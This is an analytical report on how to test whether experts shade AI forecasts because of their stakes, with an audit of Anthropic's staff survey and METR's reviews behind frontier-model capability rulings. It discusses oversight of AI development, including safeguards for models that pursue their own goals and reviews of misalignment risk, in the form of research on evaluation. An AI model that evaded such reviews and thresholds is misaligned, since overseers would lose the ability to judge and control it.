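Analysts can't observe an expert's belief directly, so they have to look for signs in the answers that a stake influenced what the expert said. The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which only the stake changes and the answers change with it. Weaker tests use existing answers, and all of them can mistake an honest error for a strategic one.

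### Randomising the stated use

An organiser can test whether answers were strategic by telling a randomly chosen half of the panel that a regulator will use its average to decide on new safeguards, and the other half that its average will go into an academic archive. The two halves should hold much the same beliefs, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference. Murrie and colleagues used this design in their experiment on forensic experts, but they had to deceive the experts about who had hired them. An AI study can avoid deception by sending each half's average where the organiser said it would go.

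A gap between the two halves doesn't show which half reported its beliefs. Experts who think a regulator will see their answers may shade them, but they may also think harder than experts who expect the answers to go into an archive. The organiser can separate these explanations by recording, before the study starts, each expert's stake and whether it should raise or lower their answers. If naming the regulator lowers the answers of experts who would bear a delay and raises the answers of those who want stricter rules, extra care is an unlikely explanation, because it has no obvious tendency to move the two groups' answers apart.

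Finding no gap is less informative, because the experts may not have believed the description, or they may all have worried about an employer who would see their answers either way. The organiser should also count how many people drop out of each half after reading the description, since uneven dropout can create a gap or hide one.

### How many experts an experiment needs

The number of experts needed depends on the size of the shift and on how much answers vary from person to person. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power), each half needs

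*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation/shift)².

If the standard deviation is 25 points, reliably detecting a five-point shift takes 2 × 7.84 × (25/5)² = 392 people in each half, or 784 in all. If LEAP had split its 339 experts in two, it would have had about a 45% chance of detecting a five-point shift and could have reliably detected only shifts of about 7.6 points or more. A staff panel of 16, split the same way, could reliably detect only shifts of about 35 points or more.

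Real answers can vary even more. LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. That is close to an even spread from 0% to 100%, which would have a standard deviation of about 29 points. With that much variation, the test would need about 523 people in each half.

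Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people. Someone who is sceptical about AI in mathematics will probably be sceptical about AI in medicine too, so the analyst can use her answer to one question to account for part of her low answer to the other. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly a person's answers correlate, and the correlations below are only illustrations.

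| Design | Assumed correlation | Experts needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each expert | None | 784 |
| Ten different questions, averaged for each expert | 0.3 between questions | 290 |
| The same question asked once before the description and once after | 0.7 between the two answers | 400 |
| Each expert answers under both descriptions | 0.7 between the two answers | 118 |

The last design needs the fewest resources, but an expert who sees both descriptions will probably guess what the organiser is testing. Asking each expert ten questions under a single description would suit a panel of LEAP's size, provided the description gives experts a reason to shade all ten answers in the same direction. If it shifts only one answer, averaging across all ten dilutes the effect.

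Tests that repeat a question also need a comparison group, because beliefs change over time. In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where electricity counts as 8. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If LEAP had announced a new use for the answers in between, then in a before-and-after comparison the whole rise would have looked like an effect of the announcement.

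Showing that the description moves experts with a stake more than it moves other experts requires a much larger sample. If half the panel has a stake, detecting a five-point difference between the two effects takes four times as many experts, or about 3,100. Few fields have that many willing specialists, so a planner may have to pool several studies or settle for detecting only large shifts.

### Randomising anonymity or accuracy pay

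An organiser who can't vary how the answers are used can still vary how they are collected, for example by having some experts sign their answers and others answer anonymously. If the signed answers average 20% and the anonymous ones 30%, concern for reputation is a plausible reason, though some people may also take less care when they are anonymous. This experiment won't detect a wish to influence policy, because anonymity doesn't reduce it.

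Varying accuracy pay tells the analyst more, because the formula given earlier predicts how the answers should respond. A steady stake shifts the report by *b*/(2*m*), so doubling *m* halves the shift. Suppose the average answer is 50% when a perfect forecast earns $50 and 40% when it earns $100. The shift must then have fallen from 20 points to 10, which puts the average belief at 30%. In general,

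average belief = 2 × (average at double pay) − (average at single pay).

This calculation removes too little of the shift if experts also dislike lying, because that dislike acts like extra pay for accuracy but doesn't double when the money does.

Pay also makes people try harder. In the inflation experiment by Drobot and colleagues, pay cut the average forecast by more than half among people who had no stake in the answer. An analyst who saw the same drop among AI company staff might easily attribute it to greater honesty. The organiser should therefore also ask the same experts some questions on which they have nothing to gain. If pay changes those answers just as much, effort is the more likely explanation.

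### Comparing people with different stakes

Most arguments about biased AI experts rest on non-randomised comparisons. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a particularly large gap in Anthropic's August 2026 survey, with 91% of responding staff expecting AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

Staff have a stake in the answer, since a belief in rapid progress supports the company's value and makes their own work look important, but that stake is a poor explanation for the whole gap between their answers and the public's. If staff really held the public's views, 61% of them would doubt that AI could do this by 2030, and about 85% of those doubters would have had to give the opposite answer. It is more plausible that the stake explains a smaller part of the gap. If 85% of staff honestly believed that AI could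 do this by 2030, for example, 40% of the doubters would have had to give the opposite answer.

Selection could also explain the gap, since people who expect AI to make great discoveries are more likely to join an AI company. If staff were drawn from the general public, 39% of whom are believers, a believer would have to be about 16 times as likely as a doubter to join for selection to explain the whole gap. But most of the public would never consider such a job, and if 70% of the people who might realistically apply were believers, a ratio of about four would be enough.

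Staff also know things that most people don't. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In Sacher and colleagues' survey, 59% of staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Staff who see this every day could sincerely expect much more by 2030.

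Knowledge and selection explain some of the other answers better than promotion does. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, notes that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Staff who wanted to advertise their product also had a reason to overrate current models, although those claims are easier to check. In both groups, those who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, a forecast that would do little to promote the product.

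Differences in method account for a little of the gap. Anthropic polled its own staff and didn't weight the 1,334 responses, while the polling company Morning Consult weighted its 10,980 adults to match the population. The public could answer "don't know", and the researchers left out the people who did, between 12% and 21% depending on the question. Counting them as not expecting the discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult asked a new sample in September, the figure had risen to 44%, so public opinion can apparently move five points in a month with no change in anyone's stake.

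A better comparison would hold knowledge roughly constant. For example, an analyst could compare Anthropic's engineers with engineers elsewhere who use agents just as heavily but own no shares in an AI company. Comparing employees who hold many shares with those who hold few would also help, though early employees tend to hold more shares and may have joined because they were the strongest believers.

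Among LEAP respondents, who all know the subject fairly well, Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. The differences were small and rarely statistically significant. In a separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) also found that respondents disagreed much more within groups than between them. These results count against a large bias shared by everyone who works in the industry.

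A moderate bias could still have escaped notice. The respondents to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 57 industry professionals and 60 economists. With a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing the two groups on one question can reliably detect only a gap of about 13 points or more. If some industry professionals shifted their answers up and others down, the shifts could also have cancelled out.

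LEAP's experts differed from the public. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath test by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. To check whether carelessness could explain the gap, Murphy and colleagues divided the public by their accuracy in other studies. They found no systematic difference between accurate and inaccurate forecasters. That makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but the experts' knowledge, choice of career or stakes could still account for the gap.

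### Answers that bunch at a trigger

When experts know the threshold that triggers a safeguard, an analyst can check whether too many answers fall just to one side of it. If the threshold is 50% and beliefs are spread smoothly, about as many answers should fall in the ten points below it as in the ten points above. Five answers in that range would all fall below the threshold by chance about 3% of the time, so a panel with only two or three answers that close can't support any conclusion.

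Even a clear cluster of answers near the threshold may reflect only a preference for round numbers. The analyst can check this by comparing those answers with the same experts' answers to questions that have no threshold. A better test is for the organiser to give each expert a different threshold, drawn at random between, say, 35% and 65%, and actually use it to count that expert's vote for or against the safeguard. If the answers still cluster near each expert's own threshold, a preference for round numbers can't be the reason.

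Bunching shows that some experts probably cared which side of the threshold their answers fell on, but it doesn't identify them, because an expert who sincerely believes 49% gives the same answer as one who lowered theirs from 65%. Bunching can also be hard to recognize when experts want different outcomes. In the earlier example, some opponents of the safeguard lowered their answers to 49% and some supporters raised theirs to 50%, so a panel with equal numbers of each would have a cluster of answers around 50% that looks like ordinary indecision.

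### Contradictions between answers

Experts who shade an answer may forget to shade the others that go with it. An engineer might put the chance of a serious incident at 5% when someone asks her directly. Asked about the steps, she gives a 40% chance that attackers will get past the safeguards, a 30% chance of an incident if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. Those answers imply

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 15%.

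The lower figure on the direct question is suspicious because that is the question she would expect a manager to read. But honest people often contradict themselves too. They forget ways something could happen until they see them listed, and few do the multiplication in their heads. They may also answer a different question from the one asked, as some of LEAP's panellists did when asked to predict a future vote.

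A question in which the expert has no stake can serve as a control. If the engineer's direct answers are also ten points too low when she forecasts the result of a public mathematics contest, she is probably bad at combining probabilities. If her answers are consistent there and contradict each other only when her launch is at risk, it is more plausible that she is answering strategically. Consistent answers are weak evidence of honesty, however, because someone who plans carefully can keep strategic answers consistent.

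The survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues allows such a check. They asked people to forecast US economic growth overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and to give the probability of each scenario. A respondent's overall forecast of average growth should equal the average of her three conditional forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. If she gives medians instead, her overall figure only has to lie between the lowest and highest of the three. The analyst has to check each person separately, because group medians can look contradictory even when every member is consistent.

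### Errors that run towards the stake

Once questions resolve, an analyst can check whether experts were wrong in the direction that would have benefited them. Critics often accuse AI experts of exaggerating progress to attract money or attention. If exaggeration were the main source of error, results would tend to fall short of the forecasts.

In the 2022 extinction tournament, the results went further than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

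| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who had less of a stake in AI, underestimated it more. Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to one, but they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they count as closer to one surprise than to four.

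The experts may still have exaggerated. Someone who believed 10% and reported 21% would have exaggerated and still appeared too cautious. Comparing forecasts with outcomes measures only the net error, and here any exaggeration was smaller than the underestimate in the experts' actual beliefs. The tournament also rewarded accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so participants had less reason to exaggerate than someone giving a newspaper interview.

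On the same tournament's climate questions, domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $3.50 from the experts and $4.50 from the superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them look more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Experts may well lean towards optimism about their own subject, and the AI results don't rule this out.

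The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that have resolved. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends.

LEAP's early forecasts also tend to be too low. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven points. The forecast was still far too low, but the size of the error depends on only a few problems.

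Something similar happened with METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

Not every forecast was so low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly the 40.7% that AI achieved. Respondents were also about right on a test of AI research skills, but they underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 points. They don't seem to habitually exaggerate short-term progress.

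The Millennium Prize question is more striking but harder to interpret. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2040. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

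The date of the solution is better evidence that the experts were too cautious than the success itself, since an honest 60% forecast should come true 60% of the time. If a 60% chance is spread over the 15 years to 2040 at a constant yearly rate, the chance of a solution in the 14 months after the survey closed is only about 7%. The figure is about 12% for an expert who said 81% and about 3% for one who said 30%. Most experts probably expected the chance to grow over time, which would make their implied figures lower still. But this is only one event, and it could have happened this early even if 7% was the right probability.

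The rules for resolving the question could also matter. The Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding its $1 million prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). If a forecasting question depended on the prize instead of the proof, experts who had been right about the mathematics might wait years for their score.

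Together, these results make it hard to argue that experts routinely exaggerate how fast AI will improve over the next few years. They provide much less evidence about forecasts of catastrophe or forecasts for 2100, where the stakes differ and few questions have resolved. They also don't show that the experts answered honestly, since experts could have lowered their estimates for fear of sounding like salesmen.

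A group's usual error can help test whether its answers were strategic. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, superforecasters predicted when AI would match their own benchmark, which gave them a reason to predict a late date. Good Judgment, a company whose business is superforecasting, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to a summary that called them "bullish" about AI. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July, AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on that benchmark. If the superforecasters' dates turn out too late, that alone won't show that pride influenced their answers, because their predictions about AI have generally been too late. The analyst would need to show that their error was larger on this question than on others.

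### A large error without an obvious stake

METR's 2025 trial of AI programming tools shows how badly the outcome test can mislead. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought AI had sped them up.

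METR paid the developers $150 an hour whatever they said, and none of them had an obvious reason to mislead it, though their liking for AI tools could have made their forecasts look like promotion. Economists and machine learning researchers made even larger errors, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%. Their forecasts were almost the same even though the two professions have rather different interests in AI.

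The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and METR has struggled to repeat it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a larger experiment begun in August 2025 gave unreliable results because more and more developers refused to work without AI. Suppose half of 100 developers save 10% of their time with AI and half save 50%. If 40 of the developers who save 50% refuse to take part, the average saving in the study falls from 30% to about 17%. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once.

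METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked with AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI, and there is still no direct follow-up study to check the original developers' beliefs against.

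These problems affect tests of experts' honesty, because a test that compares forecasts with an outcome is only as accurate as the measure of that outcome. In the example, an analyst who compared sincere forecasts with the biased 17% would wrongly conclude that every expert had exaggerated.

### Asymmetric loss

In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, the economists Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) study one-sided errors more formally by asking what losses would make a forecaster's record sensible. In the simplest version, she loses α for each unit by which the outcome exceeds her forecast, and 1 − α for each unit by which it falls short. Her best forecast is then the value that the outcome has a probability α of falling below, so the share of past outcomes below her forecasts estimates α.

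Suppose an engineer forecasts 20 benchmark scores and 16 of the results come in higher. Her α is 4/20, or 0.2, so she has behaved as if the penalty for forecasting too high were four times the penalty for forecasting too low. Her employer may punish broken promises, or she may have underestimated progress. If the 20 results were independent and her forecasts were honest medians, at least 16 results would come in higher about 0.6% of the time. But a single breakthrough can raise many AI scores at once, so the evidence that her forecasts weren't honest medians may be much weaker than that figure suggests.

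The second part of the method helps to separate the two explanations. If her penalties for error are fixed and she uses her information well, the same share of outcomes should exceed her forecasts whatever she knew when she made them. Suppose all ten outcomes exceeded her forecasts when models had just improved sharply, but only six of ten did after quiet periods. If both conditions held, we would expect about eight each time, so the pattern suggests that she was slow to adjust to the improvements. With so few forecasts, though, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

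Elliott and colleagues applied the method to International Monetary Fund and OECD forecasts of government budget deficits, and found that allowing for asymmetric losses could change whether the forecasts were judged rational. The method is hard to apply to an AI panel because it needs a long run of resolved forecasts made under unchanging incentives, which few AI experts have. It also cannot distinguish a forecaster who is honestly too pessimistic by a constant amount from one who has a reason to aim low.

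## A worked audit: the staff survey behind an AI capability ruling

Outsiders rarely see the questions behind a company's safety ruling, let alone how staff first answered them. But when Anthropic surveyed staff about Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, it published their first answers as well as the final result, and METR read the questions. The survey's sixteen answers are too few for most statistical tests of honesty, so an audit has to examine the procedure instead.

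### What a "yes" would have required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds. A model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the technical document it published with the model, explains why the ruling rested mainly on a staff survey. The model did too well on most of the automated tests for Anthropic to keep using them to rule this ability out. With experimental software, it made one program run 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold gain. It scored 0.61 on a set of small research tasks, and Anthropic could confidently rule the threshold out only for scores below 0.6. The final decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

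If the answer had been yes, Anthropic would have needed to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard and explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from a model that pursues its own goals. It already met the standard. It had also promised to write a report of this kind for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, the previous one, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on such a subjective judgement.

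The formal consequences of a "yes" were therefore small, so there is less reason to suspect that staff said no to save the launch. But announcing that a model could replace researchers would have attracted a lot of attention, and some respondents may not have known how little the rule required. The survey's title mentioned "ASL 4", which they could easily have taken to mean much heavier safeguards.

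### The questions and METR's grades

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest option, "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted those five people individually. It reports that several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their "yes", such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. After the conversations, Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either had a different or easier threshold in mind, or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

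METR graded a problem as minor if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, and as significant if it added real uncertainty but didn't overturn the conclusion. A third grade, critical, was for problems likely to affect the conclusion, and METR didn't give it to any problem.

| Feature of the survey | METR's concern | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The title and opening line named the ruling, and a table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" | The wording could lead staff to understate the model's abilities | Minor |
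| The lowest option was "Unlikely" (below 50%) | An answer could mean anything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only the five higher answers | People may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey | Minor |
| One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted a "no" | The published result was inaccurate | Significant |
| Only 16 people answered | The evidence is weak | Minor |
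| Staff judged AI's effect on their own work | METR's trial of programming tools had found such judgements unreliable | Significant |

METR didn't object to telling staff what the survey was for. The opening line described the survey as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", which doesn't favour either answer. The table's heading is harder to defend, since it showed respondents their employer's expectations before they answered.

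METR's original review lists the missing answer as a significant issue. Anthropic had told METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. Its updated review still describes the missing answer but no longer counts it as an issue, because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. In a summary published with both versions, METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original.

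### What "Unlikely" hides

Suppose all 16 staff at one company believe there is a 2% chance that the model meets the threshold, while all 16 at a second company believe the chance is 45%. Both surveys produce the same table, with 16 people in the "Unlikely" row, and either company can truthfully report that nobody thinks the model meets the threshold. But the second company should be preparing for a model that is almost as likely as not to meet it.

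How much this matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose wrongly ruling the threshold out is nine times as bad as adding safeguards too early. If *p* is the chance that the model can replace a researcher, the expected loss is 9*p* without safeguards and 1 − *p* with them, so the company should add them whenever *p* is above 10%. A respondent who answers "below 50%" could put *p* on either side of that line.

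The first answers don't narrow things down much either. If "likely" means anything from 50% to 100% and "already possible" means 100%, the average of the 16 first answers could have been anywhere from 22% to 66%.

METR was therefore right to rate the answer options as a more serious problem than the wording. A leading heading might shift an answer by a few points, but the lowest option lost up to 50 points of information even if everyone answered honestly.

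The small sample adds uncertainty. If the 15 respondents had been a random sample of technical staff, no "yes" answers would still be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with up to 18% of staff thinking replacement more likely than not. Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure because earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users of its models. That makes the sample more representative but also brings in people who may know less about what the model can do.

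### Following up one side

METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. One-sided follow-up can bias a result even without pressure.

Suppose that 4 of 16 people really think the model could replace a researcher and the other 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box.

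| Stage | People recorded as "yes" |
|---|---|
| What they really believe | 4 |
| First answers | 6 |
| After following up only the "yes" answers | 3 |
| After following up everyone | 4 |

Follow-up conversations with the six respondents who ticked "yes" correct three mistaken answers. Another respondent ticked "no" by mistake, but nobody finds that error because only the "yes" respondents are questioned. Every correction therefore lowers the count, and the final figure is three when it should be four, even though each conversation was fair and each correction was right.

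Anthropic had reasonable grounds for checking answers that contradicted each other. But several of the five people, not all of them, had given such answers, and it contacted all five. An even-handed check would also have looked for people who chose "Unlikely" while reporting very large productivity gains. Staff estimates of the gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and it is worth following up with someone who believes they are getting eight times as much done, whichever answer they chose.

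The follow-up probably didn't change the ruling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a rule the company set in advance for the first survey of this kind. Anthropic would rule the threshold out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. Four researchers each spent more than two hours testing that model on their own work, and none said it could completely automate a junior researcher.

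The first answers in 2026 would have met the same rule. Five of 16 is 31%, and the median productivity gain was 100%, or twofold. The comparison is rough because the 2026 question allowed three months of improvements. But Anthropic could have published the 11–5 split and defended the same ruling, so the follow-up changed only how strong the evidence looked.

Anthropic did not set a required number of "yes" answers in advance for Opus 4.6. It said only that a model past the threshold should get many "yes" answers across most or all of its technical areas, so outsiders can't tell how many would have been enough.

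### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original risk report alone.

Most of those months of public use came after Anthropic's decision. They support the conclusion, but they can't show that a 16-person survey was a good way to reach it in February.

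In the system card, Anthropic called this its most tenuous rule-out yet and said the model was in a "gray zone". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, more confidently describes the model as "far from" fully automating research in key fields and the risk as "very low". The two statements concern different abilities, and automating a whole field is much harder than replacing one junior researcher. If the model can't do the easier job, it presumably can't do the harder one. But a set of answers that could all be 45% doesn't establish that it is far from doing either.

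The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded "Yikes" to the use of a staff survey but added that every other developer's system was worse.

### When the company can veto the review

Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement. Because the review process was still a pilot, Anthropic held a general veto over publication as well as the right to remove sensitive information, but it used neither.

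A veto affects a reviewer's incentives much as a trigger would. If METR expects Anthropic to block any review harsher than a certain level, it has a reason to write one just below that level, because a milder review would at least be published. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation for its next review. But its reputation depends on independence, and blocking the review would have been conspicuous because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was under way.

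A veto can mislead readers even when reviewers don't soften their findings. Suppose four of ten reviews find serious faults. If companies block two of those four, readers see eight reviews, of which only 25% report serious faults instead of 40%.

METR published a review that rejected the company's main evidence, so the veto did not prevent severe criticism. It's impossible to tell whether METR would have graded anything more harshly without the veto. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions, and the terms moved in that direction.

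| METR's work in 2026 | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report (May) | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Review and editing | METR signed off the final text |
| Review of the August report's misalignment section (October) | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor changes to wording |
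| Assessment of the pace of research (November) | Redaction only | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October terms come from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had begun their work before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators, and they expected different terms after the announcement.

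Anthropic said the redactions in METR's November work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), protected information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made and to state its main conclusions. This arrangement protects the reviewer's honesty better than a veto would, but readers must still trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

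### From staff opinions to the pace of progress

Anthropic surveyed its staff again in March 2026, asking 130 employees about Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The Decoder reports that the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower and cited METR's research on how developers overestimate such gains.

The number was ambiguous as well as doubtful, because AI can change which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build a chart in one hour instead of eight. If she would never have made the chart without AI, she has worked eight times as fast on something that may be worth very little. In its own survey, METR therefore asked technical workers about the value of their work.

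Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* urged Anthropic to state what it thought the real productivity gain was. It argued that, ideally, a third party would survey employees, managers and leadership instead.

Counting output avoids asking anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Some colleagues at METR disagree.

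Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which makes the count more trustworthy than it would be as a target. If the count began to trigger safeguards, teams that wanted to avoid them could easily lower it by merging less code or writing it more compactly.

Rulings also began to rely on other comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes overall that the model didn't exceed the abilities of the company's most capable existing model. This comparison is easier to check than a forecast about replacing staff, but it depends on the ruling for the earlier model being right.

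Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. According to SiliconANGLE, the new threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI sped it up. The change addressed one of METR's significant objections from its earlier review, that AI could greatly accelerate progress without fully replacing anyone.

The new threshold could be measured, but applying it still required judgement. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

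Nobody can measure research progress accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so describing the result as "not yet" two was a choice. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

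Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's November assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment. The assessment's main measure, an index of benchmark scores, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

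The evidence still included staff opinion, because METR read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is also a judgement, which it says is substantially uncertain. The team doesn't work for Anthropic and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had not expected much acceleration. Wishful thinking is therefore a less likely explanation for what they found.

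METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Its policy counts either observed or expected acceleration, and the company based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

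This settled the ruling but left open whether the pace had already doubled. A forecast therefore triggered the rule, and readers know much less about how Anthropic formed that forecast than about the 16-person survey. The incentives had also changed. A safety report gives a company a reason to say "not yet", whereas investors like rapid progress, and a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out a known risk. But three more months of progress and METR's findings are enough to explain Anthropic's change of position without any strategic reporting.

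Anthropic has followed some of METR's advice from the first review. METR asked for larger surveys, and the March survey had eight times as many respondents, though Anthropic ran it before METR published. METR also recommended tracking other evidence, such as research spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Later rulings were about the pace of progress, so they give little sign of whether Anthropic would now word the question about replacing a researcher neutrally or offer finer answer options.

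### Other developers

Comparable public staff surveys from other developers are hard to find. The nearest counterpart is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk from AI agents working inside these companies, but didn't test how any of them decides that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's survey may look worse than other developers' methods mainly because outsiders can examine it.

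For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also asked more than a dozen biology and biosecurity experts to probe whether the model could help someone create a biological threat. They found that it was useful for summarising research and brainstorming but could not consistently produce original ideas. Anthropic used their views, along with trials and numerical risk estimates, to decide that the model was below the relevant threshold.

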